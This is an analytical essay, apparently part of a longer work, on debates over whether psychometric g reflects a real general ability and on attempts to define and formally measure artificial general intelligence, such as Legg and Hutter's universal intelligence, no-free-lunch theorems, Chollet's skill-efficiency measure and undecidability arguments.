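Critics of intelligence research complain that psychologists never tested the general factor, g, in a way that could prove it wrong, whereas a failed prediction made Gazzaniga's team give up the idea of a single agent. The critics say psychologists built g into their tests and statistics and then reported it as a finding. If the critics are right, people who expect a machine to have general intelligence may have taken the idea from a mistake about humans.

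### Three ways to assume a general factor

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, saying they had calculated a number that summarised many correlations and then treated it as a thing in the head that caused them. Gould relied heavily on the fact that rotating the axes, as Thurstone did, can make the general factor disappear with no loss of fit.

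Psychologists often answer that Thurstone's separate abilities correlate, so analysing those correlations produces a general factor again, but that factor need not be an ability. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, imagines that verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills occupy separate parts of the brain, depend on separate genes and do not improve one another. Nutrition, illness and stress would still affect all three, and children who get good teaching in one would tend to get it in another. The three skills would correlate as a result, and the general factor would be something like the quality of a child's upbringing.

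In another version of the charge, Shalizi calls the way psychologists choose tests "circular and self-confirming". They write some tests that seem to require intelligence and extract a common factor from the scores. They then accept new tests only if these correlate with the old ones, and cite the correlations among the accepted tests as evidence for g.

Critics also blame the mathematics, because the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees an apparent general factor whenever all the correlations are positive.

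### Random tables and 2,766 abilities

Psychologists often reply that g is impressive because it accounts for so much of the variation in scores. Shalizi checked how much a factor would account for if the correlations meant nothing. He generated tables of random positive correlations for five imaginary tests, and across a thousand tables a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. This is about as much as in real intelligence tests, where he put the typical figure at about a third and *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* puts it between 40% and 60%.

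In his first table, the factor accounted for 56% of the variance. When he removed the test that fitted worst, the figure rose to 68%. A psychologist who discards tests with low loadings can therefore make g look stronger without learning anything about the mind.

However, a one-factor model did not fit the same table. For one pair of tests, the loadings predicted a correlation of 0.52, but the actual correlation was 0.24. Shalizi also started with positive correlations, so this exercise cannot explain why real tests are positively correlated.

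His other simulation updated Thomson's model of overlapping bonds. It had 11 tests, the number in a widely used IQ battery, and a pool of 500 abilities that the tests could share. Each test used 1 to 500 randomly chosen abilities from the pool, plus 1 to 500 that no other test used. The model had 2,766 abilities in total, all independent of one another, and only three contributed to all 11 tests. Shalizi then gave the tests to 1,000 simulated people.

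One factor accounted for 48% of the variance in their scores, and this time the one-factor model easily passed the standard statistical check. Over a thousand repetitions with new selections, one factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance.

Shalizi concluded that the usual signs of g provide no information about what causes the scores. He compared factor analysis to a watch that has stopped at 12. Pointing out that the watch has stopped doesn't mean denying that it is noon. He didn't offer the model as a serious account of thought, and he said its main flaw was that real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that his simulated tests passed.

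### Batteries built to measure separate abilities

If tests correlate only because psychologists select them that way, a battery from designers who reject g should contain many near-zero or negative correlations. The blogger Dalliard (2013) replied to Shalizi in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* with a series of batteries from such designers.

The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and wanted to measure nine broad abilities. But all 406 correlations among its 29 tests were positive, ranging from 0.05 to 0.73. The designers of another battery, the Cognitive Assessment System, also rejected g and set out to measure four separate processes. When other researchers analysed it together with a later Woodcock-Johnson battery, they could not statistically distinguish the two batteries' general factors.

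Jean Piaget's tasks are an even better test because he wanted to know how all children develop, not to rank them. In a study of 150 children, 27 of his tasks shared a strong general factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80. The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have raised the correlations somewhat.

J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 abilities, seemed to have found an exception. He reported that up to a quarter of the correlations in his studies were indistinguishable from zero. But most of his subjects were university students, and correlations shrink when a sample covers a narrow range of ability. A later reanalysis corrected for this and found only positive correlations. The correction is reasonable, but the result is an estimate of what Guilford would have found in a broader sample.

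Dalliard's examples refute the claim that psychologists created the positive manifold by choosing tests. Test selection may still exaggerate the size of the general factor, as it did when Shalizi dropped a test from his random table.

On the other points, the two writers mostly don't address each other's claims. Dalliard treats Thomson's model as Shalizi's theory of the mind, though Shalizi had said it wasn't. They also mean different things by g. Shalizi denies that the correlations reveal a single cause, while Dalliard defends a scale on which people differ. Dalliard compares it to height, which is the sum of many bone lengths but still a real difference between people. Shalizi could agree with Dalliard that "Sampling does not disprove g" if g means only such a scale.

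Dalliard's evidence that g predicts success doesn't narrow the disagreement with Shalizi. In one large British study, g at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the differences in mathematics results some five years later. But Shalizi grants that IQ scores have some predictive power, and a total can predict results as well as a single cause can.

They do disagree about one matter of fact, which is whether anyone has argued for g from evidence other than correlations between tests. Shalizi wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had. Dalliard answers that Arthur Jensen published a book of nearly 700 pages in 1998, most of it about other evidence, including genetics, reaction times and the brain. Dalliard is right that this evidence exists. Whether it supports a single cause depends on what we should expect to see without one, and since 2006 psychologists have developed more realistic alternatives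 to a single cause than Thomson's.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Suppose a biologist surveys several small lakes and finds that those with cleaner water also have more kinds of plants and fish. The parts of a lake can help one another, so the biologist needn't conclude that some general lake quality is responsible. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) applied this idea, called mutualism, to the mind in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop good strategies for solving problems, and those strategies help the child use memory more efficiently.

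They adapted an equation that ecologists use for populations. The level xᵢ of ability i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers every other ability j. The first part describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling, Kᵢ, which depends partly on the person's biology. The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth. The second part adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. In the basic model, the ceilings differ from person to person but the amounts of help do not.

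An ability stops growing when its rate of change is zero. Setting the equation to zero and simplifying gives xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus the help it gets. With only two abilities, which help each other by the same amount m (less than 1), the correlation between them follows in a few steps:

1. The final levels are x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁.
2. Solving these gives x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²).
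3. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Leaving out the shared divisor, each ability has a variance of 1 + m², and their covariance is m + m, or 2m.
4. The correlation is therefore 2m/(1 + m²).

At m = 0.3, this is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. The abilities correlate substantially even though their ceilings have nothing to do with each other.

The more abilities there are, the less each needs to help the others to produce the same correlation, because the effects also travel indirectly through other abilities. Two abilities need an m of about 0.27 to correlate at 0.5, but sixteen need only about 0.05. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated sixteen abilities in 1,000 people with m at about 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. When they made the help stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, they got four correlated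 factors with a general factor above them, much as in real test batteries.

The general factor in this model is an index that summarises abilities, not a common cause of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference. Several thermometers give similar readings because the temperature causes all of them, whereas an economic index summarises how companies are doing without making any of them succeed. If g is an index, one person may have a high g because of an exceptional ceiling for memory, and another because of an exceptional ceiling for language.

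If every ability strengthens every other equally, mutualism predicts the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. As with Thomson's model, distinguishing mutualism from a general factor therefore requires evidence beyond those correlations.

### A shared bottleneck

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which revises Thomson's model. Thomson treated all bonds alike, but Kovacs and Conway distinguish executive processes, such as controlling attention, from processes that serve one domain, such as language or spatial reasoning. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that tests draw on executive processes more often than on domain-specific ones, so tests in different domains overlap.

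The executive processes also act as a bottleneck. Suppose a spatial puzzle requires both keeping track of the goal and rotating a shape correctly. If, to use invented numbers, someone has a 50% chance of keeping track and a 90% chance of rotating correctly, they solve 45% of such puzzles. Perfect rotation would raise this only to 50%. Trouble keeping track would also lower the person's score on word problems, so verbal and spatial scores would correlate across people even if verbal and spatial skills were unrelated.

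In this theory, there are several executive processes, and each test uses its own selection of them. This distinguishes it from the theory that g is a single general ability, though the two may sound alike. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes g on this theory as a composite of broad abilities rather than a general mental ability. If one executive process turned out to matter far more than the rest, the two theories would be hard to tell apart.

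An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* supports an executive bottleneck. People did worse on a difficult test of reasoning about visual patterns when the researchers put an extra load on their executive control, but not when the load was on their short-term storage of words or images. The same article notes that process-overlap theory doesn't list exactly which executive functions are responsible. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) examined inhibition, shifting between tasks and removing items from working memory. Without an agreed list, a defender of the theory can respond to a failed test by naming another process.

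### Other batteries, genes and injuries

The theories make different predictions about what happens if someone makes a lasting improvement in one ability.

| Theory | Why scores correlate | What else should improve |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test depends on it | Nothing, unless the general ability itself improved |
| Thomson's bonds | Tests share many small parts | Tests that use the improved parts |
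| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Most other abilities, slightly and after a delay |
| Process overlap | Tests share executive processes | Most tests if an executive process improved, otherwise few |

Other evidence separates them less well. Dalliard emphasizes a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues of people who had taken three different batteries, with 42 tests in all. All 861 correlations between the tests were positive, and the general factors from the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. Dalliard argues that Thomson's model predicts different general factors, because different tests would use different bonds and so produce different totals.

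That would be true if each battery had its own pool of bonds. But if all tests draw at random from one pool, the correlation between two tests depends only on how much of the pool each one uses, even if they belong to different batteries. Ten tests that each used half the pool would together miss only about one bond in a thousand. Two such batteries would measure almost the same total, so Thomson should have expected to find the same g in each.

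Genetic evidence is also less decisive than it looks. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues used a single genetic factor to model the overlap between the genetic influences on seven cognitive tests. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area*, which reused their model, lists samples of about 11,000 to 332,000 people for the different tests. Such a factor shows that many of the genetic variants associated with one test are also associated with others. It does not establish that those variants act on one general ability.

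Mutualism predicts the same overlap. In the two-ability case, suppose separate genes influence the two ceilings. A variant that raises only K₁ also raises x₂, by 30% as much as it raises x₁ when m is 0.3. If the genetic parts of the ceilings are independent and vary equally, genetic influences on the two final abilities correlate at 0.55, just as the scores do. Shalizi points out more simply that height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is a heritable but meaningless number.

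Studying individual genetic variants could help distinguish a single general ability from mutualism. If variants act through a general ability, each should affect the tests in proportion to the tests' loadings on that ability. If mutualism is right, each should have its largest effect on one ability and smaller effects on the rest. In *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function*, a single genetic factor fitted 12 tests poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Three correlated factors scored 0.96. There could still be a general factor above those three, as there was above Thurstone's abilities.

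The effects of brain injuries may count against Thomson's explanation. Jensen argued that if two abilities correlate because they share parts, an injury that ruins one should damage the other. Yet some patients lose one ability while keeping others that normally correlate highly with it. Dalliard quotes Jensen's comparison with two electric motors that run off the same battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, but one can break without affecting the other.

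In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues doubted whether the evidence behind this objection was robust. Even if it is, the battery doesn't have to be a general ability. Shalizi's three separate skills, which correlate because the same upbringing affected them all, could also fail one at a time.

### Growth and training

If abilities help one another grow, a teenager with a large vocabulary should later gain more in reasoning than one who started with the same reasoning score but a smaller vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were retested about a year and a half later. Each ability predicted gains in the other. The mutualism model fitted much better than a model with a single g or one in which only reasoning helped vocabulary.

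The effects were small. Vocabulary accounted for about 4% of the differences in reasoning gains, and reasoning for about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains. But Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the findings in 227 children aged six to eight, this time with three rounds of testing.

*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) offered a less interesting explanation. If a professional darts player who averages 26 points and an amateur who averages 16 both score 20, the professional will probably do better in the next round and the amateur worse, although neither has changed in skill. Similarly, among people with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have scored below their usual level. Their scores will tend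 to rise at the next test even if vocabulary does not improve reasoning.

Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data without holding people's first scores constant, and the effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains fell from 0.20 to −0.02. They also ran the analysis backwards in time. If vocabulary helped reasoning grow, the effect should have become negative, but it stayed slightly positive and was too weak to distinguish from zero.

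This is a serious problem for the evidence, but it doesn't show that mutualism is false. People with large vocabularies also tend to start with better reasoning, which may leave them less room to improve. In the original model, this almost exactly cancels the help from vocabulary, so an overall effect near zero fits that model too. More recently, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and reasoning reinforce each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* is a published comment disputing that conclusion.

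An experiment would avoid the problem, because researchers could decide at random whose abilities to train. Dalliard cites a 2013 meta-analysis of working-memory training, which found short-term gains in the trained abilities but no transfer to unrelated ones. In *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026), Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues gave 155 children 30 sessions of attention training between the ages of five and seven. They used 64 statistical models to test for transfer to untrained abilities and found no reliable effect in any, but they had no untrained group for comparison.

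Dalliard takes the lack of transfer as support for a general ability that training cannot improve. The result also fits Thomson's model, if the training improved only a few bonds. It is harder to reconcile with process overlap theory, because under that theory attention control is one of the processes that most tests share. A defender of the theory would have to say that the children got better at the particular games without improving their control of attention in general.

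Mutualism can predict weak transfer. In the example with sixteen abilities, a lasting gain in one would eventually raise each of the others by a sixth as much. If training raised one score by half a standard deviation, the others would rise by only 0.08 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The gain would also have to last. In this model, the final level of an ability depends on the abilities' ceilings and how much the abilities help one another, so the effect of practice wears off unless it raises a ceiling. Weak transfer is therefore compatible with mutualism, but most training studies could not have confirmed the theory.

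Schooling is a much longer form of training. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, current evidence is against education directly improving g. If g is a trait that causes differences in many skills, education seems not to affect it. This result is expected if g instead arises from narrower skills influencing one another, since schools could only teach those skills.

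### Differences between people and mechanisms inside them

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But when one person tries to type faster than usual, they make more mistakes. Nobody could work out this second pattern from a table of correlations between different people.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and others have argued that g, a factor that describes how people differ, need not correspond to anything that operates inside one person. A mechanism can also be essential to everyone without appearing as a factor. Every mental task requires oxygen, for example, but healthy people at sea level differ so little in their supply that a factor analysis of their test scores wouldn't detect it.

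In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, and it is useless to search for it in genes or the brain. That is a little too strong, because a genetic study could still find variants associated with the index, although they would be a mixture of variants that affect particular abilities.

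Researchers can measure the same people many times to test whether cognitive performance varies within a person in the same pattern as it varies between people. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) did this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* and found that the patterns did not match.

Demetriou and colleagues found the same in children. On the three attention tasks that the 155 children practised, scores correlated at 0.72 on average between children. Within a child, the average was 0.46, so a child who did better than usual on one task in a session was only moderately likely to do better than usual on the others. For a broader set of abilities, which they measured only three times, the averages were 0.39 between children and 0.03 within a child.

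They also tested 313 other children once a year for three years. The children's general scores were very stable, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.88 from one year to the next. If a single growing ability were responsible, children who gained more than expected in memory should also have gained more in attention and reasoning. The average correlation between such gains was 0.03 in the first year and −0.04 in the second. Differences between two imperfect scores are noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero, so these figures probably understate how much abilities grow together. But they don't support the idea that one ability drives the growth of the rest.

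The charge therefore survives only as one of reification. Psychologists did not invent the positive manifold, and they can fairly use g to summarise how people differ and to predict how well they will do at school. But they go beyond the evidence when they say that a person uses g to solve many kinds of problem. To justify that, they would need to find something in the brain that, when it improves, raises the same person's scores on every test in proportion to each test's loading on g. Researchers have proposed candidates including mental speed, working memory and brain size, but a century after Spearman they have not agreed on one.

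## From 1997: Defining AGI, and proofs about its limits

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the name "artificial general intelligence", has recalled that it appealed partly because psychologists used "general intelligence" for g. But AI researchers mostly adopted the term without the statistics behind it, although a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues does use psychologists' list of broad abilities. Critics of AGI have therefore needed arguments that don't depend on g, some of which are mathematical proofs.

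### A name for the opposite of narrow AI

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" was in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that it and molecular manufacturing would make military confrontations unstable. A country with fully automated arms factories could multiply its arsenal quickly, so each of two equal rivals would feel pressure to start first.

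METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that evaluates AI systems, quotes Gubrud's definition. It covered systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Gubrud added that they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. Proving that a machine is not conscious would therefore not show that it falls short of Gubrud's definition.

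Goertzel arrived at the phrase separately, around 2002, while looking for a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He explained in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed AGI. Goertzel thought it lacked "pizazz" but found nothing better.

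Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks, such as Deep Blue's chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research, some of which later helped make machines more capable.

A name coined in opposition to something can be unclear about what it includes, even when what it excludes is obvious. Everyone agreed that Deep Blue was not an AGI, but definitions of AGI changed. Goertzel's early definition, quoted in the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, required self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve many kinds of problem. Many later definitions dropped the first two requirements. According to Mitchell, AGI also stopped including physical skill once it was obvious that robots would keep struggling to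 handle objects, and came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This history supports the complaint that the term has too many meanings.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to replace these descriptions with a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

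Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Legg and Hutter use the word for any rule that chooses a next action from what has happened so far, so a program that presses buttons at random is an agent too.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment gives out more than 1 in total, so V is between 0 and 1.
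- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

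In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins them if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think that preferring 10 is part of being intelligent, and they wanted a measure that rewards it.

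Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess very well, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't use even simple patterns in others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher. The measure therefore distinguishes general intelligence from narrow AI. But Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning programs would score higher than people, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

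This formula gives every agent a definite score, so the charge that AGI is a contradiction looks weak. Hutter had already described AIXI, an agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

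For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from it is "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter respond by comparing their definition to that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random, but mathematicians keep the definition and improve the tests.

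The appeal to Occam's razor is more doubtful. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects giving simpler ones more weight. Guessing 10 after 8 is sensible because the sequences people meet are usually simple, but that doesn't mean success in a simple environment should count for far more than success in a complicated one, such as a hospital. The formula also doesn't specify how high a machine must score to be an AGI.

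### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines to choose from.

Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards an agent for pressing a left button and the other for pressing a right button. Agent A nearly always presses left and agent B nearly always presses right. On one machine, the left environment has a complexity of 1 and the right environment has a complexity of 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

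| | Reward in left environment | Reward in right environment | Υ on first machine | Υ on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1625 | 0.4625 |

On the first machine, A's score is (0.9 × 1/2) + (0.1 × 1/8) = 0.4625, nearly three times B's. On the second machine, B is ahead by the same margin, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter had called K "nearly independent" of the machine. One machine can run another's programs using a translator, so if the translator takes 100 bits, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to any complexity. That hardly matters for a file of a billion bits. But Υ gives most of its weight to environments with short programs, and a change of 100 bits can divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. In the example with two buttons, a change of two bits reversed the ranking.

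Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be as bad as one likes. Their method is easy to follow:

1. Take AIXI as built for one machine, and note the first action it chooses.
2. Describe an environment where that action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. Choose a new machine on which this environment has 99.9% of the total weight.

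On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also showed that on some machine, an agent that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score. They concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had proposed AIXI himself.

The choice of machine matters less for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when a program predicts a sequence, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so its bad assumptions affect its predictions less over time. But an agent that wrongly believes an action would be disastrous may never try it, and so never discover the mistake.

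Leike and Hutter admit that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones that a defender of the measure could use instead. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines can imitate one another, but his equations had no solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Legg had helped design the measure to avoid judging machines by human standards, but *agi (disambiguation)* reports that by 2023 he had come to favour human-level performance as a benchmark, on the grounds that humans are the most natural reference machine.

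These proofs support the charge that the unity of AGI comes from the observer, because somebody has to choose the weights. How much this matters depends on how often reasonable choices of weights give different rankings. If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would score higher whichever machine set the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. But people seldom need to compare programs in environments like that. If one program beats another on each of five hundred tasks that people care about, no reweighting of those tasks can reverse the result.

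### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem that seems to rule out general ability. It implies that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find at least one prize. Someone who opens the first and second boxes fails only in the two arrangements where both are empty, and succeeds in the other six. Someone who opens the first and third also succeeds in six. Letting the second choice depend on what was in the first box doesn't change this number, so no strategy beats any other.

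Now suppose that the first two boxes always have the same contents, which leaves only four arrangements. A searcher who opens the first and second boxes finds a prize in two of these arrangements, because the second box never adds anything. A searcher who opens the first and third boxes finds a prize in three. The second strategy is now better, and someone who had noticed the pattern would choose it.

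The theorem therefore depends on treating every arrangement as equally likely, and for larger problems nearly all arrangements are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand of the ways to colour Dennett's 900-dot frames black and white have a description more than ten bits shorter than a dot-by-dot list. If every arrangement of the world were equally likely, brains would be useless, because no way of learning from experience would do better than random guessing. In the actual world, tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's, and objects stay put when nobody is looking. A learner that exploits such regularities can do well on a huge range of real problems and does badly only on problems that hardly ever come up.

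Wolpert and Macready's theorem applies to an average in which all possible problems count equally, while Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler problems more weight. Neither average describes the problems people actually face, which have patterns but are not always simple.

Of the objections to AGI, the no free lunch theorem best supports the claim that nothing fits the concept, but only if "general" means better than chance over all possible problems. Humans are not general in that sense either, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used the theorem to argue that human intelligence is specialised. If "general" means able to handle most of what people handle, the theorem does not rule out AGI.

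### Chollet and the cost of a skill

Suppose three programs get the same score on a test of skill at a new card game. One needed 20 practice games, another needed two million, and the third never practised because a programmer had written the winning strategy into it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the first is the most intelligent. He thought a developer could use enough practice or built-in knowledge to give a program almost any single skill without making it any better at learning others.

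Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. Leaving out some details, his measure takes each task and computes

difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

and averages the results. Priors are what the system knew before it started, and experience is what it has seen since. If the difficulty is 0.8 and the priors are 0.1, a program that needs 0.1 units of experience scores 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one that needs 0.7 units scores 0.8/0.8, or 1. (These numbers are invented.) Chollet also designed a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, to be easy for people and hard for computers. Each puzzle uses its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

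Chollet's measure requires the tester to specify the range of tasks, so the no free lunch theorems don't count against it. But Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that both this measure and Legg and Hutter's are "highly subjective" because they rely on program length, which depends on the choice of machine. Bennett prefers to call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

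Bennett's comparison needs no weights, but it leaves most pairs unranked. Deep Blue can beat a grandmaster and a mouse can find food, so neither is more adaptable. Even a person and a pocket calculator would be unranked if the tasks included multiplying large numbers in a fraction of a second. Calling the person more general requires a judgement about which tasks matter.

Chollet's proposal also widens the gap between meanings of AGI. A machine that could do ten thousand jobs after training on enormous amounts of data for each might satisfy OpenAI's charter, but Chollet would give it a low score. This is partly a dispute about a word, but efficient learning is better evidence that a machine will succeed at new kinds of task than a long list of trained skills is. Being able to predict that success would make AGI a useful approximation.

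### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* defines a machine as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The machine must meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning new tasks quickly, combining skills, and knowing how likely it is to be right. Breadth might mean succeeding on at least 95% of tasks drawn from the distribution.

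Majumdar proves that the same machine can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. He picks one task the machine does well and one it does badly, then uses two distributions, each containing only one of those tasks. This is a weak result, because nobody would call a machine general for succeeding at a single task. Deep Blue would meet the breadth requirement under a distribution containing only chess. It would be more worrying to prove that a machine often counts as an AGI under one broad, sensible distribution but not under another.

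Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy a machine's generality, but the theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose a machine may fail on up to 5% of tasks and actually fails on 1%. Moving less than four percentage points of the distribution to other tasks cannot push it over the limit, even if it fails on all of them. An arbitrarily small change can do so only if the machine was already at the limit. The proof that robustness is impossible has a similar flaw, because it treats any failure as breaking a guarantee that permits some failures.

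The paper is still right that a claim about AGI is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks. But Majumdar goes too far in concluding that unqualified claims are undefined and that predicting a date for AGI is a category error. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h relative to a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Speed is undefined until we choose what to measure it against, but it is still a coherent idea, and a road sign can give a speed limit without mentioning the road because every driver knows what it means. People who talk about AGI have no such shared understanding, so "AGI by 2030" may well mean different things to different readers. The paper therefore supports the complaint that claims about AGI are underspecified, and its own definition is an example of how to answer it.

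### Undecidability

Majumdar's other main claim is that no program can reliably certify which machines are AGIs. He relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

If a program could always recognise an AGI, it could be used to determine whether any given computation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. For any computation, someone could write a new program that runs the computation and then, if it finishes, behaves like a known AGI. The new program is an AGI only if the computation finishes, so checking whether it is an AGI would also settle whether the computation finishes.

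This argument depends on programs that might run forever, but Majumdar's definition gives every machine a limited budget. If that budget limits running time, a tester can run the machine on a task until time runs out and count an unfinished task as a failure. The tester could in principle check every task on a finite list. If the list is infinite, a tester who knew how often each task came up could run enough tasks to cover 99.9% of the distribution, which would give the machine's success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. There might be no way to decide a case exactly on the threshold, but the theorem does not rule out recognising clear cases.

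Even where Rice's theorem applies, it isn't evidence that the idea of AGI is incoherent. The theorem applies equally to the property of adding two numbers correctly, and addition is a coherent idea. Engineers can also prove that a particular program adds correctly, because the theorem rules out only a method that works on every program. Undecidability limits what a general-purpose certifier can do, including one that a machine runs on itself, but it supports none of the four charges.

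### Kelly, Gopnik and Pinker

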